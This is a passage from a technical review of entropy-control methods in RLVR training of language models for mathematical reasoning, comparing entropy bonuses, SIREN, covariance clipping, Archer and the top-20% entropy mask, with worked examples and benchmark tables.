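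The top 0.2 per cent of tokens contribute 0.002 × 3.112, or about 0.006, to the average, which is twice the average itself. All the other tokens together must therefore contribute about −0.003, so without the outliers entropy would drift upwards. The average is what remains after positive and negative contributions partly cancel, which helps explain why intervening on very few tokens can change the whole course of entropy.

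The formula implies that these outliers must be almost all unlikely tokens in failed responses. A log-probability can't exceed 0, so if the batch average is −0.37, a token with probability 1 is only 0.37 above it. (This average matches the 0.3657 nats that Jin and colleagues measured in a model before training.) The largest advantage possible in a group of eight responses is 2.65, which gives that token a score of 0.98. A token with probability 0.01 in a wrong response with an advantage of −0.77 scores (−4.61 + 0.37) × (−0.77), or 3.26. Descriptions of the outliers tend instead to picture confident choices that training reinforces too hard. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training runs, refers to the model "aggressively reinforcing an already-confident choice". Pushing unlikely tokens further down, as training does here, also narrows the distribution.

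*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) sorts updates by whether the token was likely (probability above 0.7) or unlikely (0.3 or below) and whether the update raised or lowered its probability. Two of the four combinations lower entropy and two raise it. By the covariance formula, entropy falls when a likely token becomes more likely or an unlikely one becomes less likely.

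### What a uniform bonus rewards

A uniform bonus adds the average token entropy, multiplied by a coefficient β, to the objective. It rewards a nat of entropy equally at every token, but entropy is easiest to raise at tokens that are not forks.

Suppose the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens and the model is certain of one of them. Moving 1 per cent of the probability evenly to the other 149,999 raises the entropy from 0 to 0.99 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 16.5, or 0.175 nats. At a fork where two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, making them equal moves 20 per cent of the probability but adds only 0.082 nats. The bonus therefore rewards the first change more than twice as much, even though it moves a twentieth as much probability and introduces only nonsense.

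The strength of the bonus also depends on the token distribution. Differentiating the entropy *H* shows that the bonus pushes the leading token's raw score down by β*p*(ln *p* + *H*), where *p* is that token's probability.

| Distribution at the position | Entropy (nats) | Downward push on the leading token, divided by β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999, the rest spread over the vocabulary | 0.002 | 0.002 |
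| 0.99, the rest spread over the vocabulary | 0.175 | 0.163 |
| 0.9, the rest spread over the vocabulary | 1.517 | 1.270 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.611 | 0.178 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.673 | 0.097 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |

At a two-way fork, the entropy bonus pushes less as the two options approach equal probability. At a confident position, the push starts near zero and grows as probability leaks into the tail, which makes the leak worse. This may be why coefficients seem to have a threshold, since the reward must contain the leak early or it never catches up. The leak also affects far more positions than the forks do. Four-fifths of a 4,000-token response is 3,200 confident tokens, and a 1 per cent leak at each would put 32 stray tokens into the text, leaving the model to continue from a damaged context.

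In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied an entropy bonus to every token when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A coefficient of 0.001 did little to slow the loss of entropy, while 0.005 made entropy explode by step 40. They compared that step-40 checkpoint with the original model on an AIME 2024 problem. The original model put most of its probability for the first token on a few sensible openings. In the exploded model, the distribution was nearly uniform over the vocabulary, almost every position had high entropy, and the text was meaningless.

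Jiang and colleagues attribute the failure to the large vocabulary and long responses. Researchers usually test entropy bonuses on simulated robots, which choose an action in three to six dimensions for about a thousand steps. A language model chooses among more than a hundred thousand tokens several thousand times, and each odd choice makes the next position more uncertain.

An earlier sweep by Cui and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different threshold. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, 0.01 made entropy explode, and 0.005 held entropy steady but did not improve accuracy over the other settings. In Jiang's setup, 0.005 wrecked training. Jiang's group used a higher upper clipping limit (0.28, against Cui's default of 0.2), which could explain part of the difference because raising that limit itself increases entropy. Cui's group also tried a KL penalty towards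 the original model on every token, which stabilised entropy but lowered accuracy.

### How SIREN confines the bonus

Jiang and colleagues propose SIREN (selective entropy regularisation), which changes what the bonus counts in three ways.

The *top-p mask* deals with the tail. At each position, SIREN takes the smallest set of tokens *N* whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, rescales them to sum to 1, and computes the entropy within that set:

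$$H'_t = -\sum_{x\in N}\pi'(x)\ln \pi'(x), \qquad \pi'(x)=\frac{\pi(x)}{\sum_{u\in N}\pi(u)}$$

If *p* is 0.95, the position with a 1 per cent leak keeps only one token. Its recomputed entropy is zero, so the bonus does not reward the leak. The 0.7/0.3 fork keeps both its tokens and all of its 0.611 nats. But if the leading token's probability drops to 0.9 and the rest is spread thinly, the 95 per cent set includes about 75,000 tail tokens, and the bonus again rewards putting probability on them.

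SIREN picks positions with a *peak-entropy mask*, which ranks the tokens in each response by recomputed entropy and keeps only those above a chosen quantile. Because each response is ranked separately, even a confident response contributes its least certain positions. In 128 responses to MATH500 problems, Jiang and colleagues found that the masks selected mathematical terms such as "product", "sum" and "equation" as well as connectives such as "Given", "To" and "Consider".

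The *anchor* replaces "as much entropy as possible" with a target. SIREN averages the recomputed entropy over all the selected positions in the batch, giving H̄, and penalises the squared distance from *Hₐ*, the value of the same average at the first training step:

$$J' = J - \beta\,(\bar H - H_a)^2$$

Here *J* is the ordinary training objective. The added term pulls the average entropy H̄ toward the anchor *Hₐ* with strength 2β(*Hₐ* − H̄). If the anchor is 1.0 nat and the current average is 0.4, the term pushes entropy up with strength 1.2β. At 0.9 the strength falls to 0.2β, and above 1.0 the term pushes entropy down. A uniform bonus does not weaken or reverse in this way as entropy rises. The anchor applies only to the average, though, so entropy can fall at one fork while it rises at another.

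With β at 0.005, the value at which the uniform bonus had failed, SIREN kept entropy well above zero early in training. Entropy then rose slightly between steps 50 and 80 before settling at a higher level than with the other methods. With β at 0.001, SIREN hardly controlled entropy. So β still needs tuning with SIREN, though setting it too high does less harm than with the uniform bonus.

### SIREN's results

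The baseline was Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. It used an upper clipping limit of 0.28 and no KL penalty. All runs trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 mathematics problems, with responses capped at 3,072 tokens. Besides avg@k, Jiang and colleagues report maj@k, which checks whether the most frequent answer among *k* samples is right. The five tests are AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, MATH500 and OlympiadBench.

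| Method | AIME 2024, avg@32 | AIME 2025, avg@32 | Five tests, avg@k | Five tests, maj@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 11.0 | 3.8 | 21.3 | 39.9 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.5 | 15.4 | 44.2 | 48.7 |
| Uniform bonus, β = 0.001 | 28.0 | 14.1 | 44.5 | 49.2 |
| SIREN, β = 0.005 | 28.4 | 17.9 | 46.1 | 54.6 |

SIREN leads the uniform bonus by 5.4 points in majority voting but only 1.6 in average accuracy. Each AIME problem moves the majority score by 3.3 points, so SIREN's lead on AIME 2024, 43.3 per cent to 33.3, amounts to three problems. On AIME 2025 it led by two. The table gives one score per method, with no spread across training runs. The group also chose each method's best checkpoint by its accuracy on the full test sets, checked every ten steps. This somewhat inflates all the scores, especially for methods whose accuracy fluctuates more.

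The pattern was similar on two weaker models. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy was 36.3 with Dr.GRPO, 35.2 with the uniform bonus and 37.0 with SIREN, although Dr.GRPO beat SIREN on MATH500 and OlympiadBench. For Llama-3.1-8B the three figures were 7.3, 6.6 and 8.7.

The ablation removed the parts of SIREN in turn, again on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Version | Five tests, avg@k | Five tests, maj@k |
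|---|---|---|
| Both masks and the anchor | 46.1 | 54.6 |
| Peak-entropy mask and anchor | 43.1 | 49.2 |
| Top-p mask and anchor | 44.0 | 48.9 |
| Anchor alone | 43.6 | 52.3 |
| Both masks, no anchor | 30.6 | 44.3 |

Removing the anchor did by far the most damage. Entropy still rose too far in that run, even though it used a coefficient of 0.0001 to avoid an explosion. A uniform bonus ten times as large had not caused one, so aiming the bonus at uncertain positions doesn't make it safe and may make it less stable. The peak-entropy mask selects the positions with the most entropy, and a position becomes one of them once it starts leaking through the top-p mask.

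The anchor alone, without any targeting, also reached 52.3 in majority voting, 3.1 points more than the uniform bonus, and it beat the full method on OlympiadBench by both measures. Adding the peak-entropy mask alone to the anchor lowered both averages. This is some evidence against the idea that the bonus only needs to go to the forks, since in these results restricting the positions helped only when SIREN also restricted the vocabulary. But with one run per row, gaps of two or three points could easily be noise.

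Other methods, such as the adaptive method AEnt, control entropy by adjusting the bonus coefficient. Jin and colleagues tested a simple version that changes the coefficient during training to keep average entropy above a floor. One of their floors was the untrained model's entropy, 0.3657 nats, measured on responses to 1,000 training questions. Like SIREN's anchor, this method stops raising entropy once it is high enough, and it does so without identifying forks.

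### Restraining tokens instead of rewarding entropy

A second group of methods adds no entropy term. These methods look for the updates that destroy entropy and weaken them.

Cui and colleagues propose two methods, both based on the covariance score. Clip-Cov randomly picks 0.02 per cent of the batch's tokens from those scoring between 1 and 5 and gives them no gradient. KL-Cov penalises the policy for moving away from the one that sampled the tokens, but only on the highest-scoring tokens. These make up 0.2 per cent of tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02 per cent for the 32-billion one. With KL-Cov, entropy stayed more than ten times as high as the level where the GRPO baseline's entropy flattened out.

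| Average over seven mathematics tests | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

These gains have been hard to reproduce at the smaller size. When Jiang and colleagues ran both methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Clip-Cov averaged 43.0 in accuracy and KL-Cov averaged 44.5, compared with 44.2 for Dr.GRPO. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* compared the two methods with other algorithms on five benchmarks and found Clip-Cov best at 3 billion parameters and KL-Cov best at 7 billion.

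In that comparison Clip-Cov also broke down at 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8 per cent at step 3,600 to 0.2 per cent at step 4,000 and never recovered. The responses ran to the length limit, and the share that contained a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2 to 1.0 per cent. Clip-Cov could do little about this because its clipping, like the learning itself, depends on differences in reward between responses. When every response to a question fails, all advantages are zero, so the covariance scores are close to zero and hardly any token qualifies for clipping.

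In *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) present Archer, which sorts tokens by entropy. The top 20 per cent in each response can change in probability by up to 50 per cent in either direction before clipping applies, and they carry no KL penalty. The other 80 per cent have a limit of 20 per cent and a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.001) for drifting from the original model. The researchers argue that low-entropy tokens hold facts and basic skills that training should preserve, while high-entropy tokens determine the direction of the reasoning. They set the threshold within each response because a batch-wide threshold selected as few as 4.34 per cent of the tokens in low-entropy responses.

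Compared with GRPO with clip-higher, Archer raised the average over six mathematics tests by between 4.6 and 5.8 points on four models, from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation (53.5 to 59.1) to Qwen3-30B-A3B (68.8 to 74.6). Liu and colleagues tested its parts with the smallest model on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, where GRPO scored 26.0:

- The full method scored 29.4.
- Without the KL penalty on confident tokens it scored 26.6. Entropy fell quickly and the model began to repeat itself. A penalty five times as large gave 26.2.
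- With the same 20 per cent limit for all tokens but the KL penalty kept, it scored 27.7.
- Widening the limit for uncertain tokens to 60 per cent gave 26.0.

Both parts therefore seem to contribute, within a narrow range of settings. Dropping the confident tokens from the update lowered Qwen3-4B's mathematics score by only 1.1 points, from 67.1 to 66.0, still well above GRPO's 61.6.

Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, also restrain low-entropy tokens, but they do so because they regard these tokens as the most vulnerable to collapse. Their method, SENT, applies a KL penalty only to tokens below an entropy threshold, and a stronger one to those among them with high covariance. It also orders the training questions from easy to hard, measuring difficulty by how much a model's final answers to a question vary.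 Cao and colleagues report that SENT outperformed other entropy-based methods on six benchmarks with models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The rationale for the penalty is not entirely convincing, because a position at 0.01 nats has almost no entropy left to lose. If the penalty preserves exploration, it must do so through positions just below the threshold or through the weights that all positions share.

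### Which tokens need restraint?

These methods can treat the same token in opposite ways. The table applies their rules to three tokens. It uses the earlier batch average of −0.37 and the advantages of +1.29 and −0.77 from a group with three correct responses out of eight.

| Sampled token | Covariance score | Clip-Cov | Archer | SENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.99 at a confident position, correct response | 0.46 | Ordinary update | 20% limit, KL penalty | KL penalty |
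| Probability 0.01 at a confident position, wrong response | 3.26 | May lose its update | 20% limit, KL penalty | Stronger KL penalty |
| Probability 0.05 at a fork, wrong response | 2.02 | May lose its update | 50% limit, no KL penalty | No KL penalty |

The three methods differ most in how they treat an unlikely word at a fork in a failed solution. Clip-Cov may prevent training from lowering the word's probability, whereas Archer lets training lower it more than usual. SIREN leaves the word's own update unchanged but supports the entropy at its position if that position ranks high enough.

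Clip-Cov's score for this token may be wrong under the method's own theory. The covariance formula compares a token's log-probability with the average at the same position, but the score compares it with the average over the whole batch. At a fork with an entropy of 2.5 nats, a token with probability 0.05 is not unusual, because its log-probability of −3.0 is only 0.5 below the average for that position. Compared with that average, its score would be 0.38 instead of 2.02. Using the batch average makes tokens at uncertain positions appear likely to reduce entropy merely because every token there is fairly unlikely. The covariance methods therefore also select forks to some extent, but only in failed responses.

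None of the experiments compares these choices with everything else held equal. Archer and SENT each combine two changes, and the baselines use different clipping limits. Higher entropy also does not reliably mean higher accuracy. Cui and colleagues could adjust entropy by clipping more tokens or strengthening the penalty, but they found no relationship between the resulting entropy and performance.

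### Clip-higher as a selective tool

Clip-higher, the looser upper clipping limit in DAPO, may already do some of this targeting without measuring entropy. Wang and colleagues argue that it suits RLVR better than an entropy bonus does. It helps a token only when the model samples that token in a correct response. At a 60/40 fork, either token can use the extra room. At a 99/1 position, only the rare token can, because the other is already nearly certain, and the model samples the rare one about once in a hundred visits. The thousands of tail tokens that a uniform bonus would promote are almost never sampled, so they gain almost nothing.

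Park and colleagues give a theoretical explanation of how clipping changes entropy. When one token holds nearly all the probability, the tokens that hit either clipping limit are mostly rare ones. The upper limit therefore lowers entropy by restricting how much rare tokens' probabilities can rise, and the lower limit raises entropy by restricting how much they can fall. This effect depends on the probability being concentrated in one token. Clipping did not have it in a model with random weights, whose distribution is almost flat.

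Real models have the required shape at most positions. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the leading token had a probability of at least 0.7 at 88 per cent of positions before training and 97 per cent after 360 steps. To isolate the effect of clipping, Park's group copied a Qwen2.5-3B model partway through training and gave each copy the same next update with different clipping. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats, and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006. Clipping with equal limits therefore lowers entropy overall.

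They also removed each limit entirely from the training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with three runs per setting and four mathematics tests.

| Clipping | Pass@32 | Avg@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 1.0 |
| No upper limit | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 3.1 |
| No lower limit | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 35.6 ± 1.8 |

Without the upper limit, the model solved more problems at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32) but was no more accurate on average. Its MATH500 accuracy also varied much more between runs, at 71.8 ± 11.0 compared with 75.6 ± 2.0 with the limit. In a search over 15 combinations of limits on a smaller model, higher entropy also went with higher pass@32 but showed no clear relationship with average accuracy.

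Archer widens both the upper and lower limits at forks. By this theory, the two changes have opposing effects on entropy, and Liu and colleagues found that wider limits on uncertain tokens made entropy fall slightly faster. DAPO avoids this conflict by loosening only the upper limit.

Clip-higher still selects forks imprecisely. Meng and colleagues found that it spreads the changes to confident positions, which far outnumber the forks. It also has no target level of entropy. In the runs by Cui and colleagues, it raised entropy and accuracy at first, then became unstable, and accuracy levelled off and declined. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports a similar stall after clip-higher had prevented collapse. Between steps 80 and 200, varied words such as "wait" and "perhaps" gave way to rigid patterns built on "so" and "let", which the paper interprets as a sign of too much entropy rather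 than too little.

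## How does training on only the most uncertain tokens work?

Clip-higher affects forking tokens only indirectly, so Wang and colleagues added a rule to DAPO that targets them directly. Their method, the entropy mask, keeps DAPO's sampling, rewards and clipping, but computes each update from only the most uncertain fifth of the tokens.

### The algorithm

For each batch of sampled responses, the trainer does the following:

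1. Run the current policy over the responses and compute the token entropy at every position.
2. Find the threshold τ that only the top 20 per cent of tokens in the batch reach, which is the 80th percentile of entropy.
3. Multiply each token's clipped term by 1 if its entropy is at least τ, and by 0 if it is lower.
4. Add up the results and divide by the number of all tokens, including those multiplied by 0.

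If *N* is the number of tokens in the group of responses and *m* is the mask, the quantity to maximise is

$$J_{\text{mask}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_t m_{i,t}\,\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big)$$

$$m_{i,t}=1\ \text{ if } H_{i,t}\ge\tau,\ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

When *m* is 1 at every position, this objective reduces to DAPO's. The mask depends only on how uncertain the model is at a position, not on which token it sampled there or whether the response was correct.

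The method computes entropies with the policy being trained, not the slightly older copy that generated the responses, so the selection changes as the model does. It applies one threshold across the whole batch, rather than within each response as in Archer, so the share of tokens selected from a response can range from almost none to far more than a fifth, depending on how many high-entropy tokens it contains.

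### Two short responses

Suppose the question is "What is 3 + 4 × 2?" and the model writes two responses, "Multiply first: 11." and "Add first: 14." Each has five tokens, counting the colon and the full stop. The first is correct and the second is wrong, so the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1 and −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the model chooses between two tokens at every position and that this is the first gradient step, so every importance ratio is 1.

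The push in the table is the direct effect on the sampled token's raw score. It equals the advantage times (1 − *p*), divided by the ten tokens in the batch.

| Token | Probability *p* | Entropy (nats) | Mask | Push under DAPO | Push with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 0.6 | 0.673 | 1 | +0.040 | +0.040 |
| first | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0 | +0.010 | 0 |
| : | 0.95 | 0.199 | 0 | +0.005 | 0 |
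| 11 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0 | +0.001 | 0 |
| . | 0.999 | 0.008 | 0 | +0.0001 | 0 |
| Add | 0.4 | 0.673 | 1 | −0.060 | −0.060 |
| first | 0.8 | 0.500 | 0 | −0.020 | 0 |
| : | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0 | −0.010 | 0 |
| 14 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0 | −0.001 | 0 |
| . | 0.999 | 0.008 | 0 | −0.0001 | 0 |

"Multiply" and "Add" both follow the bare question, so they were drawn from the same distribution and have the same entropy. The mask keeps them because their entropy is the highest of the ten tokens. Both updates make "Multiply" more likely next time, which is the desired result. The mask discards 80 per cent of the tokens but only about a third of the total push, because confident tokens contribute little of it.

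If the wrong response were instead "Multiply first: 12.", where "12" is a slip with a probability of 0.01, the push on "12" would be −0.099, larger than any in the table. But the position has an entropy of only 0.056 nats, so the mask removes it. The two remaining tokens are both "Multiply", one with an advantage of +1 and the other with −1, so their updates cancel. The model learns nothing from this pair, although the wrong response contains an obvious mistake. In a real batch, other responses would supply a signal, but the mask would still prevent any direct correction of an unlikely error at a confident position.

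### Selection, not regularisation

The entropy mask uses entropy only to select which tokens to train on. It is not regularisation in the strict sense, which adds a term to the objective, such as the entropy bonus or SIREN's squared distance from an anchor. Wang and colleagues trained with no entropy term and no KL penalty.

Hugging Face's GRPO code, *grpo_trainer.py* in its open training library TRL, computes the entropies with gradient tracking switched off, so the optimiser can't improve the objective by making a position more uncertain. The mask therefore can't directly cause the runaway entropy growth that a uniform bonus can. Any effect it has on the model's entropy comes from the updates it leaves out.

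Dividing by all *N* tokens also has little effect on step size with an Adam-type optimiser, which is TRL's default according to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation. In the example, dividing by the two kept tokens instead would make each push five times as large. But Adam-type optimisers divide each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a constant factor largely cancels. A masked run therefore takes steps of roughly the usual size, in a direction determined only by the uncertain tokens.

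The documentation for Hugging Face's TRL and for ms-swift, another open training library, calls the setting `top_entropy_quantile` and cites 0.2 as Wang and colleagues' value, although TRL's default of 1.0 keeps every token. TRL's code selects positions in the sequence, but both libraries describe the setting as keeping the top tokens "at each sequence position", which could suggest that it selects among vocabulary entries. The code gathers the entropies from all the GPUs in the step, finds one threshold, and multiplies each position's loss by 1 to keep it or 0 to drop it. It adds any KL penalty after this mask, so the penalty still applies to every token.

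Hugging Face's *Paper Index* gives a configuration for replicating the main results, with a warning that TRL doesn't support dynamic sampling. Questions that the model always or never gets right therefore stay in the batch, where their tokens provide no learning signal but can still be selected as part of the most uncertain fifth. Hard questions that the model always fails may well produce uncertain text, in which case the mask would select some of their tokens in place of useful ones. A run with this configuration is not an exact test of the original method.

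### What the mask saves

As implemented, masking out 80 per cent of the tokens barely reduces computation. The model still has to write every response in full, and Hugging Face notes that generation is often the main bottleneck in this kind of training. The forward pass also covers every token, because the trainer must compute the entropies before it can rank them.

The backward pass works out how each weight should change. Zeroing a token's loss removes its own error signal, but a kept token's prediction depends, through attention, on all the text before it, so its gradient still has to travel back through those earlier positions. In principle, only the text after the last kept token can be skipped, but TRL's code multiplies that text's loss by zero instead of skipping it. The ms-swift documentation also describes discarding gradients, with no claim that this saves computation.

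*Not All Tokens Are Needed* (2026) presents a method designed to save computation. It samples and grades the full response but trains on only a random-length opening part, which shortens the sequence the trainer has to process. With Qwen3-8B, halving the amount of backpropagation this way cut peak GPU memory by 18 per cent and the time for the forward and backward passes by 29 per cent. The entropy mask does not bring these savings, because the tokens it selects are scattered over the whole response. The masked models also produced longer responses, which may increase the computation needed for training.

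### Results on three sizes of Qwen3

Wang and colleagues trained the base versions of Qwen3-8B, 14B and 32B with and without the mask on DAPO-Math-17K, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. Both setups used DAPO's recommended settings, including clip-higher and dynamic sampling. They split each batch of 512 into mini-batches of 32, giving 16 gradient steps per batch, and kept the learning rate at 10⁻⁶. Responses could run to 20,480 tokens, with a penalty that increased over the last 4,096. They tested the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench, averaging scores over 16 responses per problem.

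| Base model and training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, all tokens | 55.83 | 45.63 | 66.59 |
| Qwen3-32B, top 20% | 63.54 (+7.71) | 56.67 (+11.04) | 70.69 (+4.10) |
| Qwen3-14B, all tokens | 45.21 | 38.13 | 61.40 |
| Qwen3-14B, top 20% | 50.42 (+5.21) | 42.92 (+4.79) | 64.39 (+2.99) |
| Qwen3-8B, all tokens | 33.33 | 25.42 | 53.71 |
| Qwen3-8B, top 20% | 34.58 (+1.25) | 26.25 (+0.83) | 54.23 (+0.53) |

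The safest conclusion is that discarding four-fifths of the tokens did not worsen results on any of the three models. This is surprising, and it counts against the assumption behind GRPO that every token should get the same update.

Whether the mask *improves* training is less certain. The 11.04-point gain on AIME 2025 equals about 3.3 of the 30 problems. With 16 responses per problem, each score has a standard error of up to 2.3 points, and the difference between two scores has one of up to about 3.2. The gains at 32B are much larger than that, while those at 8B are much smaller. However, these errors cover only random variation in sampling from a finished model. Wang and colleagues don't report variation across training runs, and a second run of the same recipe might score several points higher or lower.

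They also describe a scaling trend, with larger models benefiting more. This holds on the two AIME sets, but those sets contain 60 problems in total and supply three-quarters of the 32B model's total gain over the six tests. On the other four tests, the average gain was 0.3 points at 8B, 2.0 at 14B and 1.5 at 32B. The drop at 32B may be partly because that model already scored 94 per cent on MATH500 without the mask, which left little room for improvement. Still, the evidence for the trend comes from three sizes of one model family and mainly from 60 problems, so it is only suggestive.

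The 32B scores were the best at the time for a model trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model of under 600 billion parameters. When Wang and colleagues raised the length limit to 29,696 tokens and continued training, AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 63.54 to 68.12. They extended only the masked run, so this gain can't be attributed to the mask.

### Other fractions

If forking tokens matter and other tokens don't, the results should depend on what share of the most uncertain tokens is used in training. Wang and colleagues tested this by repeating the training with different shares.

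- On the 8B model, accuracy was much the same with the top 10, 20 and 50 per cent.
- On the 14B and 32B models, going from 20 to 10 per cent lowered accuracy slightly, while going to 100 per cent lowered it considerably.
- On the 8B model, training on only the *bottom* 80 per cent lowered accuracy substantially.

They conclude that performance is largely insensitive to the exact share of tokens used for training, within a reasonable range, and that about 20 per cent strikes the best balance. These conclusions are in slight tension, and the first has better support. Performance was flat between 10 and 50 per cent, as one would expect if the most uncertain tokens provide most of the training signal and adding some others changes little.

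The bottom-80 run is the most striking of these tests, because it used four times as many tokens as the mask and still did much worse. It shows that confident tokens are a poor substitute for uncertain ones, at least on this model, but not that they are useless alongside them. Their pushes are also small by construction, as the worked example shows, so a weak result was likely whether or not forks have a special role in reasoning. The run also used the 8B model, where the mask itself brought almost no gain. The claim that confident tokens hinder learning rests on the 14B and 32B models, where training on all tokens did worse than training on the most uncertain fifth.

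The comparisons don't include a run on a *random* fifth of the tokens, which would separate the benefit of choosing uncertain tokens from the effect of updating on fewer tokens. Other groups later ran this comparison.

### Code, and a model from another family

All this training used mathematics, so Wang and colleagues also tested the 32B models on LiveCodeBench, using programming problems from August 2024 to February 2025. The models trained on the most uncertain 10 or 20 per cent of tokens clearly outperformed the one trained on all of them. The accuracy curves were noisy, so the researchers smoothed them over windows of ten points. The result makes it less likely that the mask only fits the model more closely to competition mathematics, but it may just reflect a better model overall, since the masked 32B model was ahead in mathematics too.

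The experiment outside the Qwen family went less well. Llama-3.1-8B solved only about 1 per cent of the training problems under plain DAPO and soon began repeating words. Wang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on 10,000 correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B, then ran reinforcement learning on the remaining 7,398 problems. The masked version again scored higher on AIME 2024, but both versions scored so low that the researchers call the result less convincing. The result is also not fully independent of Qwen, because the model had just learned to imitate Qwen's reasoning, perhaps including where Qwen is uncertain about the next token.

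Wang and colleagues list their reliance on Qwen models and mathematics as limitations, and warn that the right fraction may differ from 20 per cent in other settings. The peer-reviewed version, presented at NeurIPS 2025, keeps the central conclusion that the benefit of RLVR comes mainly from optimising high-entropy tokens. The experiments support the narrower claim that updates from the most uncertain fifth of tokens are enough to match ordinary DAPO on these Qwen3 models. They don't show that the improvement occurs at those tokens, because every update changes weights that all positions share.

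### Why leaving tokens out might help

Wang and colleagues attribute the method's success to exploration. In their runs, from early in training until accuracy began to level off, the model's average entropy was higher when it trained on the most uncertain 20 per cent of tokens than on the top 10, 50 or 100 per cent. It was much lower when the model trained on the bottom 80 per cent. On this account, training on uncertain tokens keeps several lines of reasoning open, and adding confident tokens closes them down. The 8B model fits this explanation less well, because the 20 per cent mask also raised its entropy but barely changed its accuracy. The researchers suggest that a smaller model lacks the capacity to benefit from the extra exploration, which is plausible but untested.

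The entropy measurements suggest a possible mechanism. In the bottom-80 run, forks received no direct update, yet average entropy fell sharply. Most of the entropy in a response is at uncertain positions, so the fall probably reached the forks through the shared weights. An update at a confident position usually either strengthens a choice the model already makes or suppresses a rare alternative, and by the covariance formula both narrow the distribution. If that narrowing spreads, the mask could preserve entropy mainly by leaving out thousands of small sharpening updates, even if forks are not especially useful tokens to learn from. The two explanations predict similar results in these experiments.

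Chu and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning generalises to unseen variants of rule-based tasks, whereas supervised fine-tuning tends to memorise its examples. Wang and colleagues propose that this is because fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce one particular next token at every position, including the forking tokens, which drives their entropy towards zero. Reinforcement learning preserves or even raises entropy at the forks, so the model can still take another route when a problem looks unfamiliar.

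This is a hypothesis, and Wang and colleagues present it as one. They measured fork entropy under DAPO but trained no fine-tuned model for comparison, and their LiveCodeBench test compares two kinds of reinforcement learning. The premise that reinforcement learning preserves entropy at the forks also depends on the training recipe. Entropy tends to collapse under plain GRPO, so clip-higher may be preserving it under DAPO. A direct test would train one base model to the same accuracy with reinforcement learning and with fine-tuning, then check whether the version with more entropy left at its forks also does better on unfamiliar tasks.

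## Does the 20 per cent result hold up in other hands?

Other groups have since rerun the entropy mask, usually as a baseline for their own methods. Averaged over several tests, it roughly ties with training on all tokens. On AIME, one group found a gain of about 6 points and another a loss of 4. The most informative experiment added a control that the original study lacked and found that training on a random fifth of the tokens worked almost as well as training on all of them.

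### Three reruns

Jiang and colleagues compared the mask with SIREN on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Li, Wu and colleagues used the mask as a control in their study of the model's attention, *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026). Zhao and colleagues trained with the mask using the script that Wang and colleagues released. All scores are percentages, and the ± values give the spread over repeated training runs.

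| Rerun | Model | Baseline | Runs | Test | Baseline score | Mask score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Dr.GRPO | 1 each | Five tests, avg@k | 44.2 | 43.3 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Dr.GRPO | 1 each | Five tests, majority vote | 48.7 | 49.8 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | DAPO | Several (3 for DAPO) | Four tests, avg@8 | 34.39 ± 0.47 | 34.35 ± 1.14 |
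| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | DAPO | Several (3 for DAPO) | AIME, avg@8 | 5.83 ± 0.89 | 1.84 ± 1.34 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | DAPO | 1 each | MATH500, avg@32 | 83.0 | 82.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | DAPO | 1 each | AIME 2024, avg@32 | 24.4 | 30.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | DAPO | 1 each | AIME 2025, avg@32 | 17.7 | 23.6 |

All three groups used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. At 8 billion the original gain averaged only half a point, so one would expect the reruns to show roughly a tie. They did not test the much larger gains at 14 and 32 billion parameters.

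In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, most of the mask's loss in average accuracy came from one test, AMC, where it scored 57.2 against 61.1. The mask led in majority voting because it solved two more problems from AIME 2024 and one more from AIME 2025. Each method was run only once, so neither difference is strong evidence that one method is better.

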